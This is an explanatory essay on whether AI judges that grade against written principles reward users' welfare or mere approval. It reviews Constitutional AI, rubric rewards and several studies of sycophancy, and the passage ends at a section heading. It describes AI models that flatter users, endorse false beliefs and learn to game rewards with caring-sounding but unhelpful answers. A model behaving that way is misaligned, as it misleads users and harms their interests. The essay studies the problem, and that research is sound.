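# Do AI judges that grade against written principles reward human welfare or approval?

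## Written principles, AI judges and the other two sources of reward

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained to answer people. It first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of it. Further training shapes how it answers, and much of that training uses rewards. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning and call the model being trained the policy. After many thousands of adjustments, the policy has the habits that earned high scores, including some that the developer did not intend.

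Developers get rewards from three sources. Users react to a product's answers, for example by pressing a thumbs-up button. Paid raters read two answers to the same prompt and choose one. An AI judge, which is a language model that scores or ranks another model's answers, can do the raters' work, and developers often instruct it to apply a document of written principles called a constitution. Critics suspect that users and raters reward whatever pleases them. Whether an AI judge serves users better depends on what the principles describe, how faithfully the judge applies them, and whether anyone can tell what is good for a person from the text of a conversation.

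### Users' reactions and raters' choices

Users' reactions are cheap to collect and come from the person the answer was meant to help, but they come before that person has acted on the answer. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o and soon withdrew the update because the model had become too flattering. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted and called "relatively thin", the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's published rules already discouraged such behaviour, so writing a principle down does not by itself put it into the reward. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, uses the episode as an example of the gap between specification and behaviour.

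Paid raters are one step further from the conversation. Since no team of raters could score every answer during reinforcement learning, developers train a preference model on the raters' choices to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The model's score then serves as the reward. Raters' choices depend partly on the question they are asked. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares several collections of such choices. In one, made by the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In another, Chatbot Arena, users of an open platform voted between answers from different models. Both groups showed only a modest preference for the more agreeable answer.

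### Constitutional AI, step by step

Anthropic, which makes the chat model Claude, developed the best-known method for having an AI judge do the work of human raters. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues described it in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The method is no longer current, but later methods still use parts of it. An earlier assistant had learned to dodge sensitive questions, and the researchers traced this to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. They wanted to train a model to refuse such requests and explain why, without using any human labels for harm.

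Bai and colleagues began with a model that human feedback had trained only to be helpful, so it would comply with almost any request. They gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, for which the model recommended an app. They told the model to list the ways in which its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal, and then to rewrite the answer to remove those problems. They repeated this critique and revision four times for each of 182,831 prompts, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a language model, using one of 16 principles drawn at random each time. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful. The researchers then took a fresh model, which had only learned to continue text, and trained it to imitate the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers to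 keep it useful.

The judge enters in the second stage. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate language model, the judge, received the conversation, both answers as options A and B, and a principle for choosing between them. One such principle asked which answer was less harmful, and told the judge to pick what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Bai and colleagues did not simply record the letter that the judge produced. They took the probabilities P(A) and P(B) that it gave to the two options and computed

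target for A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)).

If the judge gave A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the target would be 0.75, a clear but not certain preference for A. These graded targets worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. The researchers also tried letting the judge reason in writing before it chose, but this made its verdicts nearly certain every time. Policies trained on those verdicts drifted toward extreme answers, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent.

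They then trained a preference model on the judge's choices and used that model's score as the reward for reinforcement learning. The judge did not grade the policy during this step. Its choices influenced the policy through the preference model, as raters' choices do in the older method.

People still supplied a good part of that reward. The preference model learned from 182,831 comparisons about harm made by the judge and 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness made by human raters. The 16 principles dealt with harm, so any effect of flattery on the reward would have come through the helpfulness comparisons. Crowdworkers also compared the finished models in conversation and found the new ones less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels. This is good evidence that an AI judge can replace raters on a question that raters answer well, but it is hardly evidence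 either way on flattery.

When Bai and colleagues trained too long against the preference model, the policy began adding stock reassurance to its answers, a failure that bears on flattery. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one such model firmly rejected the idea and then told the questioner, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The reward was based partly on what a friendly person would say, and it seems to have rewarded friendly phrases wherever they appeared.

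### Rubrics and weighted sums

A choice between two answers gives the developer little idea of why one of them won. A newer form of AI judging therefore uses a rubric, a list of separate criteria that the judge scores one by one. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a large one. They used an Anthropic model to turn the constitution that Anthropic had published for Claude into 329 items, each with a definition, a scale and guidance for the grader. For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward is

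R(x, y) = w₁s₁(x, y) + w₂s₂(x, y) + … + wₖsₖ(x, y),

where sⱼ is the judge's score on item j, wⱼ is the weight of that item, and k is the number of items in use. A positive weight pays for a behaviour and a negative weight penalises it. Gaebler and colleagues made each item run in one direction only. Feedback can be too harsh or too soft, for instance, and they scored these as two separate items, since a single scale with the right amount in the middle would have no sensible weight.

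Many earlier rubric methods set the weights by hand. Gaebler and colleagues estimated them instead. They had a model rank a set of candidate answers under the constitution's guidance, then fitted the weights that best predicted its rankings from its scores for the 89 items that mattered in their experiments. Because the same model did the ranking and the scoring, any bias it had could enter the reward twice. The developer can inspect the weights and change any of them without collecting new judgments.

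### What the published principles ask for

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*, the document behind that rubric, that helpfulness does not mean "pleasing the user" and that Claude should avoid being sycophantic. Sycophancy is unwarranted agreement, praise or deference given to please. Claude should also not encourage "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" if this is against the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and may rely on Claude for that. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to. Claude should also give "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user".

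A judge would need to balance these lines against others in the same document. Askell and colleagues call moralising and paternalism disrespectful, and they want Claude to treat people as adults "capable of determining what is good for them". They also hope that people will leave a conversation "feeling better off", but flattery may make people feel that way, at least briefly.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it calls "our formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*. The February 2025 version permits the assistant to "politely push back" when a request runs against the user's best interests, and contrasts it with a sycophant who agrees to everything. Under the same version, the assistant should be a firm sounding board and not "a sponge that doles out praise", a line quoted by the AI news site The Decoder. The Model Spec also gives heavy weight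 to the user's freedom. In the February version, OpenAI (2025) let the context of a conversation override as many instructions as possible, partly to "avoid being paternalistic", and by October OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) described the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". An August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

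Both companies tell their models to resist flattery and to respect the user's choices. Neither instruction specifies how much of one to give up for the other, a trade-off that the weights determine in a rubric.

### Approval, welfare and agreement

Approval is a favourable reaction to an answer at the time, such as a thumbs-up or a rater's choice. Welfare is how well a person's life goes, including effects that appear after the conversation. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want AI companies to offer a mode optimised for long-term well-being. The later effects they name include less regret, steady progress toward goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. They point out that approval and welfare can move in opposite directions. An athlete may hate a training session that she is later proud of, and a smoker may enjoy a cigarette while despising the habit.

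Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists in. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. Desire theorists hold that it goes well when people get what they want, and many of them count only the desires a person would keep if well informed. Defenders of an objective list hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Approval falls short on all these accounts. Hedonists have to add up pleasures over a whole life, and a thumbs-up reflects only one moment. Desire theorists have to ask whether the wish for praise conflicts with other wishes that matter more to the person. On an objective list, approval is at most weak evidence that a person has the things that are good for them. The constitution's phrase about what a person would endorse on reflection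 is close to the desire account, while its talk of flourishing recalls the Aristotelian tradition that Anderson and colleagues also cite, in which a good life consists in acting well. A judge could follow both in most conversations and still have to choose between them in a few.

Agreeing with people serves their welfare when they are right, as they often are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore separate justified agreement from inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing, or failing to challenge, a claim that calls for correction or qualification. Their grader first labels each claim the user makes as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, based on religious or moral values, or about a private experience that nobody else could verify. It then places the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Letting an invalid claim pass counts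 as inappropriate agreement, while strongly challenging a valid claim counts as a different error, inappropriate pushback.

A single answer that agrees with the user may be sincere, so Gaebler and colleagues have their judge compare it with new answers to a version of the prompt that omits the user's opinion. If the substance differs, the judge scores the original answer as sycophantic.

### One request under the three sources

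Suppose a user writes several angry paragraphs about a partner who forgot an anniversary and walked out of an argument. The user concludes that the partner has stopped caring, and asks the model to agree. The model could agree and call the partner selfish. A more careful answer would acknowledge the hurt, say that a forgotten date is weak evidence of indifference, and ask how the partner would describe the argument.

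When the reward comes from users' reactions, the person giving it has just asked for agreement. Many would press thumbs-up for the first answer, though some welcome a question that slows them down. But the user knows things that nobody else in the process does, including what the partner has done on other days.

A paid rater has no stake in the quarrel and may find the careful answer more sensible. But a rater told to choose as if they had written the request is supposed to adopt the user's point of view, including the anger. Different instructions, such as picking the answer a good friend would give, could well reverse the choice. A written principle can therefore steer human raters too, and part of any advantage an AI judge shows may come from the principle.

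Under the 2022 procedure, the AI judge would probably never have seen this conversation. Nothing in it resembles a request for harmful content, so it would have counted as a matter of helpfulness and gone to human raters. A judge working under the present constitution would have relevant passages to apply, and Anthropic has also trained Claude on more specific guidance about relationships. With a rubric, the outcome can depend on the weights the developer chooses. Suppose an invented rubric gives a weight of 1 to acknowledging the user's hurt, −2 to endorsing a claim that the user's account cannot support, and −1 to lecturing the user. The agreeable answer scores 1, 1 and 0 on these items, for a reward of −1. The careful answer lectures a little, so it scores 1, 0 and 0.5, and wins with a reward of 0.5. If the developer changes the weight on endorsement from −2 to −0.25, the agreeable answer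 earns 0.75 and wins, although the principles, the judge and the scores are the same.

The user may also be right. If the partner has been cruel for years and the anniversary was only the latest occasion, agreement would be justified and the careful answer would harm the user by raising doubt. The conversation could be identical in either case. Removing the user's opinion, as Gaebler and colleagues do, would not settle whether the user is right, because a model that simply believed the one-sided account would give the same answer with or without the closing request. A grader would need to know what happened between the two people to label the claim as valid or unsupported.

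## Arguments that a judge could reward welfare, and arguments that it could not

An AI judge that reads the complaint about the forgotten anniversary knows less about the partner than the user does. It may still give a better reward, because the user hopes to hear that the partner is selfish and the judge gains nothing from hearing it. Most arguments for AI judges start from this detachment, and some arguments against them dispute how detached the judges are.

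### The case for a judge

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest why a judge's distance from the user might matter. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), models learn from raters' choices. A rater may prefer an answer that endorses a user's false belief because it seems kinder, even if she knows better, or because she shares the belief. People who label answers to their own prompts usually hold the beliefs they expressed, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such labelling makes models more sycophantic than labelling by independent raters, though they did not test this. If they are right, an AI judge has the advantage of not having written the prompt, but so does a paid rater. The judge would lose that advantage if it had learned the user's misconception from the same web pages.

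A developer can also tell a judge what to ignore. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tried an early form of this on the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They began the model's input with a dialogue in which a person explicitly asks for truthful answers, then sampled many answers to each question and kept the one it scored highest. The answers chosen this way were more truthful than those chosen without the dialogue. The preference model, which had learned partly from human choices, was the same in both cases, so a short piece of text was enough to change what it rewarded. The experiment tested truthfulness, which is much easier to specify than welfare.

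An instruction to ignore flattery is harder to write, because flattery and deserved encouragement often use the same words. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that an answer is sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief, preference or view of themselves, the answer shifts toward it, and the shift compromises accuracy or independent reasoning or omits a correction the user needed. To check the last condition, they suggest asking whether "a knowledgeable, honest, objective advisor" would have said something materially different. Encouraging a user who is unsure of an idea to think further passes this test, but dropping an earlier objection and praising the user's judgment without reconsidering the objection fails it. Li and colleagues sensibly recommend that AI judges use explicit rubrics that spell out borderline cases, but a judge can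 apply the test only if it can already identify what such an advisor would say.

Finally, a developer can read and revise a written standard, whereas a human rater's reasons mostly go unstated. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed how such revision might be done systematically. They wrote 185 principles in the form "Choose the response that…" and had a small open model, Llama-3-8B, apply each one to 1,800 conversations for which people had already chosen between two answers. The model's choice matched the human one 57.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some principles did hardly better than guessing, and a developer could drop those.

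But Kyrychenko and colleagues scored their principles against human choices, which may reflect approval. The principle that did best overall, at 62.5 per cent, was about close caregiving, while principles about caution with medical advice and about not giving financial advice scored 51.3 per cent. If people prefer warm answers whether or not the answers help them, a principle about caring would match their choices, and one that protected them from pleasant but bad advice would look useless. A developer who revised a constitution using these scores could bring back the bias that the constitution was meant to remove.

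### The argument from prohibitions

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that rules about what to avoid create less pressure to please than judgments about what is better. A rater comparing two answers must weigh accuracy, tone, length and much else, and the right weights depend on who is asking and why. The resulting choice records only which answer the rater preferred. Highly rated answers tend to agree with the user, so a model that learns from many such choices can learn to agree instead of learning what made the answers good. Cheng thinks no amount of extra data would solve this.

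Cheng argues that looking for faults is simpler. A rater can check whether an answer contains instructions for making a weapon without weighing anything else. Each prohibition permanently rules out some answers. As prohibitions accumulate, fewer answers remain, until nearly all of them are acceptable. Cheng compares this to chess, where a grandmaster usually wins by not losing.

Cheng then claims that this explains why Claude is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on human preferences, citing Sharma and colleagues. Their study did not find that Claude was less sycophantic. They tested two Claude models, two from OpenAI and one from Meta, and all five were consistently sycophantic. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98 per cent of questions when a user questioned its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4 held up best when users suggested a wrong answer. All five models had also learned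 from human feedback, so the comparison could not separate the effect of constitutions from that of preferences. These models are long out of date, and Claude may well be less sycophantic than its rivals now, but that would not show that prohibitions were the cause, since companies' training differs in many other ways. The original constitutional method also kept human choices for helpfulness, and its appeal to a friendly person was not a prohibition.

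Kyrychenko and colleagues provide better evidence. Using principles from Anthropic's constitution, they trained two versions of a small model on 11,230 conversations about harm, then had a separate copy of Llama-3-8B compare their answers with the original model's. The version trained on all 58 principles won 63 per cent of comparisons on avoiding aggression and 62 per cent on caution with medical advice, but only 26 per cent on friendliness and 25 per cent on putting humanity first. Models seem to follow prohibitions more easily, as Cheng would predict, though positively worded principles had matched human choices better, with odds about 27 per cent higher. But the lowest score, 23 per cent, was on a principle about ethical sensitivity that Kyrychenko and colleagues had classed as negative. The prohibitions that did well were also more concrete than the positive principles that did badly,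 which may explain the difference. Since the training conversations were all about harm, it is not very surprising that the model got better at caution and worse at friendliness.

A ban on flattery is also probably not the sort of rule Cheng has in mind. To apply it to the anniversary conversation, a judge has to decide whether agreement is warranted, which depends on the kind of context that prohibitions were supposed to make irrelevant. Cheng also assumes that prohibitions never conflict, but Anthropic's constitution warns against both sycophancy and moralising, and an answer that takes great care to avoid one can easily commit the other. A vague answer may avoid both without helping anyone. Cheng concedes that helpfulness and appropriate tone may be hard to capture in negative rules, and would reserve prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency. The argument therefore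 covers flattery about facts but not most emotional support.

### When optimisation increases agreement

Cheng relies on Shapira and colleagues for the mechanism by which training amplifies agreement. Their result is more conditional than Cheng's summary suggests. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to some prompt before reinforcement learning, and r(y) the reward for that answer. In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training produces the policy

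π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β r(y)) / Z,

where β measures how hard the training pushes toward high reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer with a higher reward gains probability at the expense of one with a lower reward.

Now take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that endorse it and those that do not. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the probability of endorsement by

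p₁ p₀ (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here p₁ and p₀ are the original model's probabilities of endorsing and of correcting the belief, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) over endorsing and correcting answers. Agreement grows exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the original model almost never endorses the belief, p₁p₀ is close to zero and training of moderate strength changes little. When β is small, the condition reduces to endorsing answers getting a higher average reward than corrections. When β is large, the highest rewards dominate the averages, so a few endorsing answers with very high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average.

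The gap in reward comes from the labels. A common type of preference model assumes that the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability of preferring the first answer to the second. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds of preferring the endorsing answer over all pairs of an endorsing and a correcting answer. If raters' choices fit the model, the reward favours endorsement on average exactly when this average is positive.

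Raters can therefore prefer agreement most of the time without producing a reward that favours it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters compare one answer that agrees with the user against ten equally likely corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer to each of nine corrections with probability 0.6, which gives log-odds of about 0.41 each. The tenth correction is so clear that they choose the agreeing answer over it only 1 per cent of the time, for log-odds of about −4.6. The agreeing answer wins 54 per cent of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so weak training would make agreement slightly less common.

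Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour endorsement. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or an unfounded challenge, generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with the reward models. On 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the theory predicts, choosing from more answers made agreement more common on the prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher, and less common on the rest.

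### An AI in the labeller's place

The derivation doesn't require a human labeller. If an AI judge makes the comparisons, its log-odds replace the raters', and agreement grows or shrinks by the same rule. Shapira and colleagues count their analysis as support for feedback from explicit rules or from other models, because they trace the problem to people's preferences rather than to how the preference model learns. That inference holds only if the judge is less biased toward agreement than the people it replaces. Some bias may well remain, since Sharma and colleagues found that preference models sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one.

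A small example with invented numbers shows what a better judge would fix and what it would not. Suppose the reward for an answer is

reward = perceived welfare + b × agreeableness,

where b is the weight that agreeableness gets in the judge's scores, whether or not anybody intended it. The user with the angry paragraphs could receive a frank answer, which says that a forgotten date proves little, or a flattering one, which says that the partner is selfish. A third answer could be worded with great care and advise the user to say nothing until the partner apologises, which would prolong the quarrel.

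| Answer | True welfare | Perceived welfare | Agreeableness | Reward at b = 0.5 | Reward at b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 7 | 7 | 2 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| Flattering | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Caring in wording only | 4 | 8 | 2 | 9.0 | 8.2 |

Of the first two answers, the flattering one scores higher when 5 + 9b is greater than 7 + 2b, which means b is above 2/7, or about 0.29. At b = 0.5 it leads by 1.5 points. If the original model gives each answer half the time and β is 1, training then raises the flattering answer's share from 50 to 82 per cent. At b = 0.1, training lowers its share to 21 per cent. A judge that reduces b in this way does what its advocates hope for, even if it doesn't remove the bias entirely.

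Shapira and colleagues also derive a direct correction, which subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. They choose the smallest λ that stops agreement from rising above its original level. For the two answers at b = 0.5, this λ is 1.5, and the flattering answer goes back to 50 per cent. Applying the penalty requires a way to recognise endorsement, possibly an AI judge. Shapira and colleagues warn that soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality, and that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may exploit the detector's errors.

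The third answer endorses nothing, so the penalty does not apply to it. At b = 0.1 it beats the frank answer by 8.2 to 7.2, and it would still win by 8 to 7 if b were zero. If the original model gives the three answers equally often, training with β = 1 and b = 0.1 changes their shares to 25 per cent for the frank answer, 7 for the flattering one and 68 for the third. The average reward rises from 7.1 to 7.8, while average true welfare falls from 5.3 to 4.8. A developer who tracked only flattery would see it drop from 33 to 7 per cent and conclude that the training had worked. Something similar happened on a small scale when Bai and colleagues' policy learned to add stock reassurance to its answers.

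### Where the judge and its principles come from

The gap between perceived and true welfare could come from the judge's own training. Developers usually build a judge from a chat model, which has typically learned from human approval. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, add that researchers validate AI judges by checking whether they agree with human ratings, which helps only if the ratings are meaningful. In one dataset they examined, people rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request that differed only in its technical phrasing. Across all pairs with the same meaning, 16.7 per cent of ratings differed by more than 30 points. A judge that reproduced such ratings perfectly would have learned how people react to wording.

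Ghafouri and colleagues apply the same doubt to the principles. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people give opinions on questions they have never thought about, and that the same person may answer differently months later. Most people would agree that an AI should respect autonomy, but many of them may have no settled view of what that requires. Their support may also depend on phrasing. "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" are roughly equivalent but could get different levels of agreement. If so, two equally careful surveys could produce different constitutions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue this by analogy and ran no experiment on principles. They propose checks, such as asking about the same principle in different words, or making people choose between two principles they have endorsed.

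Forced choices matter because a search for consensus tends to leave out the difficult questions. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) built a constitution from statements that members of the public had voted on, and dropped those that divided the voters. It left out a statement that AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another that it should put individual liberty and personal responsibility above collective welfare. How far an assistant should press people for their own good is a similar dispute, and a vote might well remove it too, leaving a judge to settle it without guidance.

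The objection is weaker against a constitution that a few people wrote after long thought, as Anthropic's staff did, though we can't infer from their reflection what users would endorse. Some evidence also suggests that vague principles can be good enough. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the team behind Constitutional AI tried replacing a detailed constitution with a single instruction to do what is good for humanity, and the resulting model detected harm better than one trained on human feedback. But people largely agree about what is harmful in the cases such tests use, and much less about questions such as whether someone should leave a marriage.

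### Welfare after the conversation

Even a judge with excellent principles can grade only the transcript, and the effects that matter most may come weeks after it ends. Anderson and colleagues describe this as a credit-assignment problem. If someone regrets a decision in March after forty conversations since January, it is hard to say which answers should lose reward, and most people will never report the regret. Because this feedback is rare and noisy, training drifts toward more plentiful feedback, such as ratings of the latest answer. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Telling the user once that the other person is probably just busy may be reasonable, but giving the same answer over several weeks can delay an honest look at the situation, even though no single reply was a mistake.

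Anderson and colleagues suggest several substitutes for the missing signal about welfare. The easiest is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective or keeping emotional support separate from endorsement. An AI judge with a rubric could do this now, but somebody would still have to check that the behaviour leads to better outcomes. A developer could also train a model to predict from a partial conversation how things will turn out, or compare whole conversations by whether people ended up with less regret. Both of these need reports from users days or weeks later. All of these methods require someone to decide what counts as a good outcome, and a written principle can help with that decision but can't confirm that it is right. Anderson and colleagues answer the objection that follow-up would be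 unreliable and intrusive by saying it should be voluntary and minimal. They add that developers already optimise for engagement, which also shapes people's lives and which nobody audits.

Companies would offer the proposed well-being mode widely, and users would choose whether to turn it on. They would also choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks along with them, or a coach who challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing evidence or the user's own stated goals, and the user could overrule it. Companies would have to disclose what each mode optimises. The ordinary assistant would remain for tasks such as coding, where a user's immediate reaction is a reasonable guide.

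The obvious objection is paternalism, because any measure of well-being contains contested values and a coach can become coercive. Anderson and colleagues answer that people choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback and can leave at any time. They admit that some paternalism remains, because defaults, labels and interface design still steer people, and they want companies to audit those design choices as well.

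This reply works well for someone who calmly asks for a coach and later finds the coaching unpleasant. The earlier choice is also a preference, and probably closer to what the person would endorse on reflection than a thumbs-down in the middle of an argument. The reply is less convincing for the people Anderson and colleagues cite to show that the problem is urgent, such as users who spent days in a spiral of delusion while a chatbot encouraged them. Many of them would not have chosen the mode, and those who had could switch it off at the first disagreement. Anderson and colleagues would have the assistant watch for signs such as lost sleep or growing certainty on weak evidence, then slow the conversation down and ask whether the user wants a different mode. If the user says no, the developer has to choose between respecting that answer and protecting the user.

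## What users and paid raters reward

The case for an AI judge depends on how badly users and raters judge responses. If they reward flattery only occasionally, even a good AI judge has little to improve, and a mediocre one could make things worse. Some researchers had suspected for years that people reward flattery, and in 2023 Sharma and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the choices used to train Anthropic's preference models.

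They took 15,000 pairs of answers for which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and how well the answer matched the user's views. Sharma and colleagues then fitted the equation

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. The weight αᵢ measures how much feature i affects the choice when the other features are equal, and σ turns the sum into a probability, so that a sum of zero gives 50 per cent. The equation correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices on pairs that the researchers had not used to fit it, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data.

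Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers also had an advantage. When people and preference models compared convincing answers that confirmed a user's mistake with answers that corrected it, both tended to prefer the truth, though not reliably. Selecting answers or training a model to score well with Claude 2's preference model made some kinds of sycophancy more common and others rarer. Later papers often cite this study for the claim that raters teach models to flatter, which is a stronger conclusion than the study reached.

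The equation also gave an answer the same credit for matching the user's belief whether or not that belief was correct.

### When the user is right

Bhattacharjee and colleagues went back to the Anthropic data, along with two other collections, using the grader that labels each of the user's claims before scoring how far the answer agrees. The grader is an AI judge, so they checked it against people. Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers as inappropriate agreement or not, and the grader matched their majority on 275, or 92 per cent. In the other 24 cases, it flagged an answer that the majority had passed. On a second set of 99 examples, it matched the agreed verdicts of five experienced annotators on 92. In both cases the annotators settled their labels after discussing disagreements, so the figures measure how well the grader reproduces one team's considered view of sycophancy, and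 outsiders might agree with it less.

The third collection, Community Alignment, comes from annotators in five countries who chose among four answers at a time. For each collection, Bhattacharjee and colleagues subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable. The first four rows of the table give this gap in percentage points. The last two rows give the result of the same subtraction for answers that the grader flagged as inappropriate agreement or inappropriate pushback.

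| Comparison | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Inappropriate pushback | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

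The overall gaps are small. Excluding the many tied pairs, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59 per cent of the time in the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data and 52 per cent in Community Alignment. A figure of 50 per cent would mean no preference.

In the Anthropic data, the gap is 14.5 points for valid factual claims but only 3.4 for invalid claims about morals or relationships, which suggests that raters don't simply like agreement. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred answers that resisted invalid claims of that kind. Raters in all three collections also avoided answers that challenged a user who was right, and in Chatbot Arena this avoidance was twice as strong as the preference for inappropriate agreement. Much of the apparent preference for flattery is therefore a reasonable preference for answers that don't dispute true statements.

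Chatbot Arena's 23.4-point gap on invalid moral claims fits the simple story. Only about 18 per cent of its examples touch on morals or relationships, but the angry user with the forgotten anniversary would fall into that group. This user makes a claim that nobody else can check and plainly wants agreement. For unverifiable claims from users who seemed closed to disagreement, the gap was 17.2 points in Chatbot Arena, 5.6 in Anthropic's data and −1.4 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions matter, since someone voting on an open platform may pick what they personally like, while an annotator in a study of values may think harder about what an assistant ought to say. The collections also contain different questions and answers, so the audit can't isolate the effect of instructions.

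The finer splits depend on the grader's labels. When two other models graded the same answers, each pair of graders agreed only 71 to 78 per cent of the time on whether an answer contained inappropriate agreement. The main grader flagged 42 per cent of answers, and the others flagged 31 and 32 per cent. All three found a positive overall gap in every collection, so the direction of the main result looks secure.

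A small gap can still cause harm in training. If most agreeable answers in a collection deserve to be preferred, a preference model may learn to reward agreement itself, even with users who are wrong. Shapira and colleagues' derivation implies that hard optimisation can enlarge even a slight bias of this kind. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this, since their model learned from judges' rubrics rather than from these human choices.

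### Flattery before preference training

If raters were the main source of flattery, flattery should appear when a model starts to learn from their choices. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this on three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a saved copy after each stage of training. Each model first learned to continue text, then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and finally trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

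Yang and colleagues ran three tests on every copy, measuring how often it abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, how often it sided with the user's opinion on politics, philosophy or language technology, and how far it validated people who asked for advice. In all nine combinations of model and test, the sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92 per cent of the score after preference training. On the advice test, SmolLM3's score rose from 41 to 77 per cent during supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 74 per cent after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average.

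Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity in each model that accompanies sycophantic answers, confirmed that strengthening or weakening it changed the model's behaviour, and measured how strongly each dataset evoked it. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning, which also used far more data than preference training. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, and would shift some of the blame from people's preferences to the developers who choose the data.

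Two of the tests have a weakness that Bhattacharjee and colleagues would recognise. The opinion test counts any agreement with the user's view as sycophantic, and the advice test counts validation that may be deserved. The test of correct answers avoids this problem, and on that test preference training lowered the score for two models and raised it for one. A more serious limit is that these recipes train on fixed sets of pairs. A company that optimises for longer against a preference model, or adds the reactions of live users, could see a larger effect. Approval may also influence training earlier than it seems, if some of the example answers come from older chat models that had learned to please users.

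Yang and colleagues' result implies that if a developer replaced raters with a judge that was neutral about flattery, the policy would keep most of the tendency to flatter that it learned during supervised fine-tuning. To remove it, the judge would have to recognise flattery reliably and penalise it.

### People judging advice about themselves

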